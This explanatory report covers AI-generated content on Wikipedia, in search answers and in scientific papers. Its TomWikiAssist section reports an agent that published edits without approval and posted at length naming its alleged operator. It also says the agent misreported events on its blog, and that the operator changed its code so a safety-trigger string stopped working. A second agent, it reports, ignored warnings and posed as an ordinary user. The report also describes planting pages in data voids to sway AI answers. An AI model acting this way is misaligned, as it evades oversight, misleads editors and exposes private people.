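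### How much new text comes from AI?

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gives an early estimate of how many new Wikipedia articles contain AI-generated text. The study used two AI detectors, set to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, all of which would be false alarms. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles, and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy. AI may not be the cause of the lower quality, since people were already writing poor articles to promote themselves before chatbots.

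The share then seems to have grown. The commercial detector Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because they come from a different detector and include drafts, some of which never become articles. They also cover only new pages. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) puts the effect of language models on Wikipedia's articles at about 1% in certain categories. Both results can be right, because most of the encyclopaedia is older than ChatGPT.

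The fall in early 2026 may mean that contributors submitted less AI text as Wikipedia tightened its rules, or that they submitted just as much in a form that Pangram misses. Newer models write differently from older ones, and some programs reword AI text to disguise it.

A standard correction for detector errors estimates the true share of AI text as the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Pangram's false alarms appear to be rare. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a recent version flagged 2 of 20,100 control pages. But it may miss a good deal of AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested it on 105 articles from websites that earlier reporting had linked to AI-generated content, and it did not flag 31% of them. Some of those articles may have had human authors, in which case Pangram's true miss rate would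 be lower.

The share of text Pangram flags as AI-written can't by itself show whether Wikipedia's rules are working. If Pangram caught 69% of AI text in both periods, the true share fell from about 29% to about 23%. But if its detection rate fell from 69% to 53%, the true share stayed at about 29%.

### Real references that don't support the text

Patrollers could once catch AI text with a quick search for the titles it cited, because chatbots often cited books and papers that didn't exist. The best evidence that this has changed comes from Wiki Education, an organisation that trains students and other newcomers to edit. It accounts for about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia, according to its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026).

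In 2025, Wiki Education ran the AI-text detector Pangram on all 3,078 articles that people in its programmes had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half of the staff then spent a month comparing those articles with their sources. They expected invented references but found them in only 7% of the articles. More than two-thirds had plausible sentences that cited real, relevant-looking sources, but the sources didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

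A sentence that fails verification may still be true, so the audit doesn't give an error rate. It also had no comparison group. Students miscite sources without AI too, and only a similar check of unflagged articles could show how much the chatbots added to the problem. Still, people who had read their sources would be unlikely to write articles in which nearly every sentence failed verification. Most of the edits that the staff reverted had looked acceptable on a cursory reading, as the sentence about the bridge did to the volunteer who passed it.

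In *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) describes an example from WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers find and repair AI-written text. An AI-written passage in the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited German and French sources. Both existed, but neither was about the point it was cited for, and the French one concerned a different organism. Few people reviewing beetle articles in English would know enough German and French to discover this.

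Wiki Education's staff spent far longer repairing the articles than the newcomers had probably spent making them. The staff moved recent work back to practice pages, cut some articles down to a few lines and proposed others for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors then cancelled several of the deletion proposals, so the community may not agree on what to do even after someone has checked an article.

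### TomWikiAssist's two weeks on Wikipedia

Wiki Education's newcomers mostly used chatbots and put the text into articles themselves, but in March 2026 the agent TomWikiAssist published its own edits without review. It edited articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new ones. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a newsletter account of the episode, describes the agent's article on Long Bets as a competent summary that could pass a casual review. Patrollers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

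The agent soon replied that it ran on Anthropic's model Claude and used OpenClaw, software that lets a model act autonomously. It added a notice to its user page accepting responsibility for checking its sources. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor, the administrator Chaotic Enby, blocked the account.

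A blocked user can normally still write on their own talk page. Less than a week later, Chaotic Enby asked on the agent's page what it had been for, and the agent answered at length, naming its alleged operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity, but the editors couldn't tell whether the name was correct or who was responsible for the disclosure. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. The editor later found public records showing that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts.

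The agent then posted a complaint on its talk page under Wikipedia's conduct rules. It objected that an editor had called it a "clanker", that the string interfered with its participation, and that questions about its operator were an attack on a private person. The block prevented it from filing the complaint formally, so it asked uninvolved editors to file it. Instead, an administrator removed its access to the talk page.

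In *The Interrogation*, a post on its blog, TomWikiAssist calls the block for running an unapproved bot "Fair" but objects to what followed. The post isn't a reliable record, because it leaves out the conduct complaint and claims that the string doesn't affect the agent's responses, although the agent had stopped replying the first time. But its claim that the editors barely mentioned the edits themselves is plausible, since they could establish in minutes that an unapproved agent had written the articles, whereas checking them would have taken hours.

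The patrollers caught the agent by its prose, without needing to find a factual error, and it then confirmed their suspicion. An agent that wrote less recognisably and denied being an agent might have lasted much longer. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used home internet connections that made it look like an ordinary user. They blocked that account too.

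Neither case is strong evidence of damage to articles. According to The Wikipedian, TomWikiAssist caused far more drama on its talk page than harm to the encyclopaedia. It mostly took up volunteers' time, including in a discussion of AI agents with more than 140 comments from over 36 people. Some editors suspected that TomWikiAssist was a person pretending to be an agent, which makes the case less certain as evidence of what agents do on their own. One editor replied that the response should be the same either way, which is true when deciding whether to block the account.

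### The ban on AI-written text

Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist before it banned AI-written article text, though several press reports reverse the order. Its rules had become stricter over the previous half-year, but they did not yet cover all such text when patrollers found TomWikiAssist.

| Date | Event on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Editors adopt fast deletion for pages with clear signs of unreviewed AI text |
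| 24 November 2025 | A guideline forbids using language models to create new articles from scratch |
| 6 March 2026 | Patrollers flag TomWikiAssist |
| 20 March 2026 | Editors ban AI-generated text in new and existing articles |
| 24 September 2026 | The visual editor begins to warn people who paste text from some chatbots |

Willison (2025) reproduces the November guideline and the reason for it, which was that models are not good at creating entirely new articles. But someone could still ask a model to rewrite half of an existing article without breaking that rule. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, administrators were receiving more reports about language models, and editors felt overwhelmed. Chaotic Enby, also named in the press as Lebleu, proposed the March rule, under which "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited".

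The rule has two exceptions, according to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, an article by Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues in Wikipedia's community newspaper. Editors may use a model to copy-edit their own writing or to help translate an article from another language edition into English. A person must review the suggested changes, and Reporters' Lab quotes a condition that the model must not "introduce content of its own." Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2 in favour, while other reports give 44 to 2. Some supporters of a ban wanted to go further, including David Lovett, a veteran editor, who told Reporters' Lab that the rule wasn't strict enough.

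Wikipedia's editors can't check every source, so authorship serves as a rough guide to which text is likely to fail a check. If they could check every source, it would be reasonable to object that Wikipedia should judge each sentence by its accuracy, not by who or what wrote it. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes the organisation's use of Pangram as this kind of rough guide. Staff remove flagged text from live articles, then ask the person who added it to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the person can do so, the text may go back. This procedure is fairer to a careful writer than a strict ban, but it works because Wiki Education has paid staff and knows its participants.

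### Enforcing the rule

The fast-deletion rule, called G15, covers only the most obvious cases. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing limits it to three indications, one involving remarks a chatbot addressed to its user and two involving citations. A page with a leftover chatbot reply offering to expand a section would qualify. A citation to a book that doesn't exist can also count, but editors must first rule out a typing error or a dead link. 林 reports that one faulty citation isn't enough to settle a case. The page's creator can object on its talk page.

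These limits protect honest contributors, but they suit older AI text better than newer AI text. If only 7% of the flagged articles in Wiki Education's audit had fake sources, a search for fake sources would have missed the other 93%. Someone who deletes the chatbot's remarks before publishing removes the other clue. The guide warns editors that tidying an article's style can accidentally hide the signs of AI without fixing the claims.

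Editors also can't use a high detector score as grounds for deleting a page quickly. This is sensible, because if a detector wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 human-written pages, the writers of 100 pages would face false accusations. In a forum thread called *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused over an article they had mostly written. They found seeking a remedy "bruising", and Wikipedia's arbitration committee and the Wikimedia Foundation rejected their complaints. This is only the editor's side of the dispute, but false accusations risk driving away experienced volunteers, the people Wikipedia most needs to keep.

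The newest measure is a check that runs before publication, when someone pastes a long enough passage into the visual editor. The software looks for hidden information showing that the text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. If it finds any, the person must either remove the text or give a reason for keeping it. The check doesn't assess whether the sources support the passage. It may help a student who doesn't know the rule, but an agent can avoid it by submitting edits directly instead of pasting them.

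Early warnings seem to change what newcomers do. After Wiki Education began sending automatic emails in the second half of 2025, Pangram flagged text that 5% of participants had added to live articles, compared with the roughly 25% of participants that Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend. In its July 2026 update, Wiki Education reports that Pangram flagged just over 10% of student content, a different measure that was also lower than before. Notifying students that a detector has flagged their text could also lead some of them to disguise it, and Wiki Education concedes that it has no good way to measure how much Pangram misses. Pangram provides its service to Wiki Education free of charge.

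### Letting AI check the sources

If checking sources takes too long, AI might do some of it. A volunteer has built a tool that compares a cited source with the sentence it is supposed to support. According to 林, Lebleu told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the tool makes mistakes, but it could still save a lot of work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cited sentences lack support, and a tool flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 sound ones. An editor who checked the 170 flagged sentences would find 80 unsupported ones, compared with about 17 if the editor checked 170 at random.

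These figures are invented, and the saving depends on what editors do with the other 830 sentences. If they don't check those, they make an error of omission for each of the tool's 20 misses. The tool also can't open many printed books. In the bridge case, a program with no access to the county history could confirm only that the book exists.

AI is less risky when it suggests work for a person to do. Wiki Education asked students in seven classes to fill in an anonymous survey whenever they used AI, and students called it helpful in 87% of the 102 responses. They used it to identify missing sections, newer information and reliable sources they hadn't found. For example, if a chatbot suggests that a population figure is outdated because a newer census exists, the student can look up the number, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes. The survey doesn't show whether the articles became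 more accurate, since students judged the help themselves.

*Machines in the Margins* (2025) reviews 51 papers on generating Wikipedia content automatically. It concludes that programs can produce every kind of content found in Wikipedia articles, though rarely all at once, and identifies clear opportunities for AI agents. But most of the papers measured success with automatic scores or, more rarely, the opinions of non-experts, and Wikipedia's editors played little part. A program can therefore score well with paragraphs that an editor would reject.

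### Editions with few fluent readers

404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reports that translations from an organised project, OKA, introduced errors. Translation is arguably a more useful kind of AI writing than most, because a good article already exists and someone who knows both languages can compare the two versions line by line. In response to the errors, OKA began using a second AI model to compare translations with the originals. Its representative said that initial results were promising but that the model wouldn't replace human verification.

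Those checks need people who read the target language. A huge number of people could notice a mistake in an English translation, but a small edition may have only a handful of active editors. Machine translation makes it easy for outsiders, often trying to help, to add text in a language they don't speak, and they can't tell whether it is good prose or nonsense.

The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia is the best-known case. Kenneth Wehr, who ran it, found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its articles, many with the help of machine translation. In 2025, the committee responsible for Wikipedia's language editions agreed to his request to close it. Greenlandic speakers lost little usable information, but they lost a place where future contributors might have started.

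By 2013, a bot called Lsjbot had created a million short articles across several Wikipedia editions by inserting data into sentence templates. If a bot like that gets something wrong, its operator can correct the data or the template and repair every affected page. A language model's mistakes vary from one page to the next, so someone fluent in the language has to read every page.

Larger editions also lack some of English Wikipedia's resources for dealing with AI text. The Chinese edition's page for cleaning up AI text dates from 29 September 2026 and was still a placeholder in October, according to 林. A related project was still being planned. English editors can delete and repair AI text partly because they have spent three years compiling a guide to its signs. Much of that guide describes habits of English prose, so volunteers elsewhere would have to work out the equivalent signs in their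 own language.

### Grokipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by its AI model, Grok, rather than by volunteers like Wikipedia's. If AI can do this well, it could take over the volunteers' work.

Much of Grokipedia's quality comes from Wikipedia's volunteers. When PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, ran Grokipedia's article on "Monday" through a plagiarism checker, 96% of the text matched Wikipedia's article, which had 22 references. The article on "culminating point", a military concept, was also a copy, except for a citation to the wrong chapter of Carl von Clausewitz's book. The article on the Adele song "Hello" differed much more from Wikipedia's, and it cited several Instagram videos that repeated information without naming a source, which Wikipedia generally doesn't accept as references.

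PolitiFact picked out individual articles, so these examples don't show how common the faults are. They do suggest that copied articles and articles Grok writes itself carry different risks. A copied article is about as accurate as the original was on the day of copying, while the accuracy of an article Grok writes itself depends on how well Grok chooses and reads its sources.

Grokipedia also has far fewer articles than Wikipedia on lesser-known subjects, where a new encyclopaedia would add most. The Signpost (2026) describes a study of about 1.4 million Wikipedia pages on notable people. Grokipedia covered only about 170,000 of them at launch, mostly those that already had high visibility. The study also raises the more hopeful possibility that competition for readers might spur Wikipedia's editors to greater effort, and cites a Wikipedia edit that information on Grokipedia may have inspired.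 Editors can benefit when a rival includes something they missed, provided they check it before adding it.

Copying also makes errors harder to remove. If Grokipedia copied the sentence about the bridge, it would become one more source that only seems independent. A Wikipedia editor who read the county history could quickly correct Wikipedia's article, but Grokipedia's copy would stay wrong until Grok revised it.

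## What do AI answers and AI-written pages do to search?

Someone who asks a search engine about the stone bridge may never open an encyclopaedia, because an AI-written answer appears above the links. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they ever read such answers, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*.

AI can damage search in several independent ways. An AI answer can misstate its sources. AI-written pages can crowd the index, the stored copy of the web that a search engine looks through, even if the engine writes no answers. And even an accurate answer can keep a reader from visiting the site it came from.

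### From a question to a cited answer

Google's AI Overviews reach more than two billion people. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes how a version of Google's Gemini model writes them from pages that the search engine finds, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. Each claim in an overview should trace back to a page, unlike a sentence that a chatbot writes from memory, which has no particular source. The answer to the bridge question could go wrong at any step.

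| Step | What the system does | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Decides whether to write an answer and chooses search terms | The terms assume that the flood destroyed the bridge |
| Retrieval | Collects pages that match | The county history exists only in print, so the search misses it |
| Ranking | Selects the pages to use | The newspaper's anniversary piece beats a page about the repairs |
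| Composition | Writes sentences from those pages | "Closed after the flood" becomes "collapsed in the flood" |
| Citation | Attaches links to the sentences | A link leads to a page that mentions the bridge but no collapse |

A later step usually can't correct an error made in an earlier one. If the search finds only the encyclopaedia and the newspaper, a model that summarises them faithfully will report a collapse. In other cases, the search finds the right page but the model summarises it incorrectly. One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, although according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

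Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the US in March and April 2026, and Google wrote an AI overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for searches worded as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type full questions know less about the topic and depend more on the answer, but they didn't study users. Sport made up half of the sample, so the rates for everyday searches may differ.

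### What counts as a wrong answer?

In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which includes attributing a false claim to an outlet that never made it. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's, but in less than 25% for each of the other three assistants.

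The 45% includes answers with problems other than false statements, such as opinion or satire presented as fact, according to ASIS International. For questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems was 37%, down from 51% in a BBC study published eight months earlier.

The New York Times commissioned a test of whether Google's AI Overviews get facts right. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI. The overviews were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% after Google upgraded to Gemini 3. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) describes one error, in which the overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened in 1986, and all three websites the overview linked to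 were flawed in some way.

The answers became harder to check as they became more accurate. The linked pages did not support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. Taking accuracy into account, the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable through the links fell from about 54% to about 40%.

The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong target answers, that people don't search this way, and that Oumi used one AI model to grade another. Wrong target answers would mostly make correct overviews look mistaken, so the true accuracy may be higher than 91%. But wrong target answers don't explain why the links got worse, because link quality depends on what the linked pages contain.

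Xu and colleagues tested the links in overviews for searches that people had made. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and had an AI model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims: 7.0% weren't mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by at least one, and 1.4% were claims on which the pages conflicted with each other. As with Wiki Education's audit of Wikipedia articles, an unsupported claim may still be true, so the 11.0% isn't a rate of factual errors.

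Xu and colleagues got their 11% by counting single claims, while Oumi got its 56% by judging whole answers. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, and 58% of overviews had at least one that their sources didn't support, so the two studies' results are closer than the 11% and 56% suggest.

The 11% may also be too high. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media and video sites, and some weather pages changed before their program reached them. If those sites' pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Health overviews did better than most, with support for almost 95% of claims.

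A medical answer can match its sources and still be dangerous because of what it leaves out. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a later study of health answers, the vast majority of those overviews lacked basic medical safeguards. For example, an overview about a baby's fever could pass a claim-by-claim check against its sources but not mention when to call a doctor.

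### Would the ordinary links have been better?

The Decoder points out that Oumi's test didn't cover ordinary search results, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without the overviews. Web pages are often wrong too, and spammers have long tried to push their own pages up the rankings.

Xu and colleagues scored sources from 0 to 1, based on expert and public ratings of news sites. The pages cited in overviews averaged 0.73, and all the links on the same results pages averaged 0.61. Half of those links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. But many people read only the top of the list, and the first link scored slightly higher than the overview for the same search (0.78 against 0.74). The researchers could score only about half of the links and 60% of the citations. An earlier audit that they cite used cruder categories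 and found that AI Overviews drew on less credible sources than ordinary search did.

Google says its AI Overviews are "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results". About 30% of the sites the overviews cited didn't appear on the first page of results, though these were slightly more credible than the ones that did. The objection is mostly about transparency, since nobody outside Google knows how the system chooses its sources.

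Ordinary search links also let readers see from the headlines when sources disagree, unless a leading question returns only sources that agree.

### AI-written pages in the index and the results

AI systems now write about half of new English-language articles on the web, according to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite, an agency that helps companies attract visitors from search, ran three AI-text detectors on 55,400 articles and found that the share had stayed near 50% since early 2025.

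Many web pages are older than ChatGPT, which lowers AI text's share of the web as a whole. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24% of pages had AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share rose by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), puts the AI-written share of English-language pages at only 10% in July 2026, although both teams used the detector Open Pangram. The Pew figure is the share of pages the detector flagged, while the higher estimate also allows for detectors' mistakes. Missed AI text could explain the whole gap only if the detector overlooked about six in ten AI-written pages. The teams also sampled the web differently, which may explain some of the gap.

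Pages that rank well or that many other sites link to are less likely to be AI-written. The table adds figures from an audit of four AI search tools and from Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, which covers Google results from June 2025.

| Pages examined | AI-written share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New English-language articles, early 2026 | 50% | Graphite |
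| Pages on the least-linked sites, August 2026 | 27.5% | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |
| Pages on the most-linked sites, August 2026 | 11.6% | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |
| Articles in Google's first two pages of results | 14% | Graphite |
| Articles in first place on Google | 7% | Graphite |
| Articles cited by ChatGPT or Perplexity | 18% | Graphite |
| Sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Perplexity | 16% | *Synthetic Sources?* |

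Google may be filtering out AI text, or AI-written pages may rank low because they are new and few sites link to them. Either way, someone who clicks Google's first result is much less likely to land on an AI-written page than the 50% figure suggests. Graphite's *Pure AI Content Rarely Ranks* similarly reports that mostly AI-written pages make up 12% of results.

Bing seems to filter less. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites whose text was mostly AI-written. Of its 10,000 how-to searches in 2025, 44% returned at least one such site in the top ten. The median position of these sites was 12th, compared with 11th for other sites. People who mass-produce pages may favor how-to topics, so the share could be lower for other searches.

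Some owners run many AI-written sites. He and Govindan traced 18 such sites to one advertising account. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and attributed its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together, the sites had published more than 290,000 posts.

Readers can no longer tell much about who writes a site from its age. About two-thirds of the AI-written sites in Bing's results existed before 2023. One web address had belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later carried generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

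These counts probably miss many sites built with newer models. In September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the website builder Wix, and their method classified none of them as AI-written. None of the prevalence studies checked whether the AI-written pages were accurate, so the counts don't measure how much the pages harm readers. Invented instructions for fixing a gas boiler could do serious harm, unlike a plumber's home page written by a chatbot.

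### Topics with too few pages

A low average share of AI-written pages offers little protection on topics that few people have written about. A topic is called a data void when a search for it finds few or no credible pages. Suppose an AI search answer draws on five pages. If 200 sound pages cover the topic, someone who plants a false page must get it ranked above nearly all of them. If only two sound pages exist, the false page gets in almost automatically, and three copies of it on different sites would outnumber the sound pages.

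The stone bridge is in a data void because the only accurate account of it is in a printed book. Nobody set out to exploit that, but someone could. According to Shopifreaks' *Google’s AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026), people can manipulate AI Overviews with self-published blog posts, as a BBC podcast host has demonstrated. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but not how often people use it or whether it would work on a topic with many competing pages.

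### Why two audits of the Pravda network disagreed

Some call the tactic of flooding the web with text meant for AI systems "LLM grooming". Researchers have argued about whether the pro-Kremlin Pravda network grooms chatbots this way on a large scale. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about training a language model.

According to Lawfare, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found far less repetition. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to an article from the University of Technology Sydney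 (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The researchers wrote in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* that the chatbots made most of those references to debunk the content.

The choice of prompts can account for much of the difference. NewsGuard based its prompts on claims that the Pravda network was promoting, so it tested chatbots on the topics where Pravda pages were most likely to turn up. Alyukov and colleagues also asked about subjects that mainstream outlets had covered well, and the references to Pravda sites were concentrated in answers about subjects that those outlets had covered poorly.

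Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim one time in three when the topic is a data void and never otherwise. An audit made up only of data-void prompts would produce a rate of 33%, while an audit with two data voids among its 13 prompts would produce a rate of about 5%. These proportions are invented, but they show that both teams could have measured the same chatbot correctly. Riddle also argues that the two findings are compatible, because propaganda does best on obscure topics until they attract attention.

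The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots refer to. In an experiment reported by Odessa Journal, researchers asked chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine and related subjects. The chatbots referred to Russian state or pro-Kremlin media in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions and about 25% of answers to openly manipulative ones. These figures can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's, because a chatbot can refer to a source without endorsing it.

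The UTS article also describes a small retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers. One of the claims was that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. This is weak evidence that NewsGuard was wrong, because fact-checkers may have written about the claims in response to the publicity, which would have filled the data void before the retest.

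Neither audit shows how often ordinary users see such claims, since that depends on what people ask. The best remedy depends on which side of the dispute is right. If the network's volume is the problem, developers can block its sites, as the TildeOpen team did when it selected training data. But if the problem is data voids, another network could fill them after the first is blocked, so publishing a reliable page on the subject would help more.

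### Fewer visits to the sources

People who write reliable pages usually need visitors, and AI search answers reduce how many they get. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. Because the experiment was randomised, other changes in people's habits probably don't explain these results. Participants who saw the overviews didn't report being more satisfied with their searches. Another study, which wasn't randomised, estimated that AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

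The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. A survey of premium publishers found a smaller median fall of 10% in traffic from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with the previous year. It didn't separate the effect of AI Overviews from other causes.

Not clicking can save readers time, for example when they only want to know what year a museum opened and the overview gets it right. But at least half of the pages that the overviews cited carried advertising, so their publishers lose income when readers don't visit. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but it loses potential editors. Readers who don't click also can't see when a cited page doesn't support the answer.

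Xu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which publishers that lose income do less original reporting, leaving later AI answers with weaker sources. They didn't measure it, but data voids (topics with little reliable information online) suggest how it might happen locally. If a town's newspaper closes, nobody publishes the accurate article that would have kept the next false claim out of the answers.

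The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority have both opened inquiries into AI Overviews, and US courts have acknowledged harm to publishers in antitrust proceedings. When Xu and colleagues collected their data, a publisher could keep its work out of the overviews only by using settings that also affected its place in ordinary search. Publishers that opted out therefore risked losing the visitors they still had.

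Xu and colleagues suggest that Google could share revenue, pay for licences or make the links more prominent. Payment would help a newspaper even if nobody clicked, but it wouldn't bring Wikipedia new editors or lead readers to a page that contradicts the answer. More prominent links might do both if people clicked them.

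## What is happening to scientific literature and open-source projects?

Scientific journals and conferences usually have other researchers in the field review a paper before accepting it. Open-source software projects, which publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, usually have their maintainers review those changes first. Both kinds of expert take years to train, and many do the work unpaid, so their numbers grow slowly. Meanwhile, chatbots and agents have made it quick to produce a paper, a code change or a bug report.

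Suppose a team of reviewers has 100 hours a week and receives 50 submissions that take two hours each. If submissions double and the team still spends two hours on each one it reviews, its backlog will grow by 50 a week. After ten weeks, a new submission would wait ten weeks for review. The team could keep up by spending one hour on each, but it would miss more errors. To avoid both outcomes, it must turn some work away unread, find more reviewers or make submissions quicker to check.

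The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had 17,886 reviewers for 24,661 submissions in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). At three reviews per paper, each reviewer would have about four to write. The conference could recruit more reviewers from the submissions' 76,159 authors, but first-time authors may not be ready to judge others' work. Review was also unreliable before the rush of submissions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, in which whether a paper was accepted depended a lot on which reviewers it got.

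### References to papers that don't exist

Chatbots sometimes invent references, and authors who don't check them include them in their papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched two large databases, and then Google Scholar, for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references also fail to match, for example because the databases don't cover the source, so the researchers counted only the increase in the share of unmatched references over the level before chatbots became common.

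| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (preprints in social science, law and the humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued through the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. This method can't show which references are fabricated, and anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the total. But papers with more signs of AI writing had higher rates of unmatched references, which suggests that chatbots are a major cause. Most of the growth came from papers with a few unmatched references among many real ones. That looks more like authors accepting a chatbot's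 suggestions without checking them than like people faking whole papers.

A study in The Lancet by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer fabricated references than Zhao and colleagues did. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the Lancet study identified a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central implies about one fabricated reference for every seven papers. Both teams found a steep rise, and the gap between their figures probably comes mostly from what each team counted. Topaz and colleagues verified references that carried a standard identifier, which an invented paper may well lack, while Zhao and colleagues' figure is a statistical estimate covering all references.

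Reviewers at leading conferences have missed fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 such references in 53 papers, about 1% of those NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-technology conferences over 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

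Journals catch few of the fabricated references that reach them. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and were later published, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. Moderators at arXiv don't audit reference lists, but they filter out slightly more fabrications because the papers they reject have 4.5 times the fabrication rate of those they accept. An estimated 78.8% of fabricated references still get through. Reviewers have an understandable reason not to look up every reference, since they could spend that time on the methods and results.

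A program can do the lookup instead, and Ansari proposes that conferences require this check at submission. People would still have to examine the references it flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, used conservative manual checks and confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated. One of the 30 had a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, so a search for the title alone would have missed the fabrication.

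Looking up a citation may also become a less dependable check. Google Scholar increasingly lists nonexistent works because other papers cite them. Someone who searches for an invented title there may find an entry and conclude that the paper is real, much as the reader in the bridge case found the same mistake in two places. Even when a paper is real, a lookup doesn't show whether it supports the claim that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch more common than invented titles.

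### Hundreds of papers from one health survey

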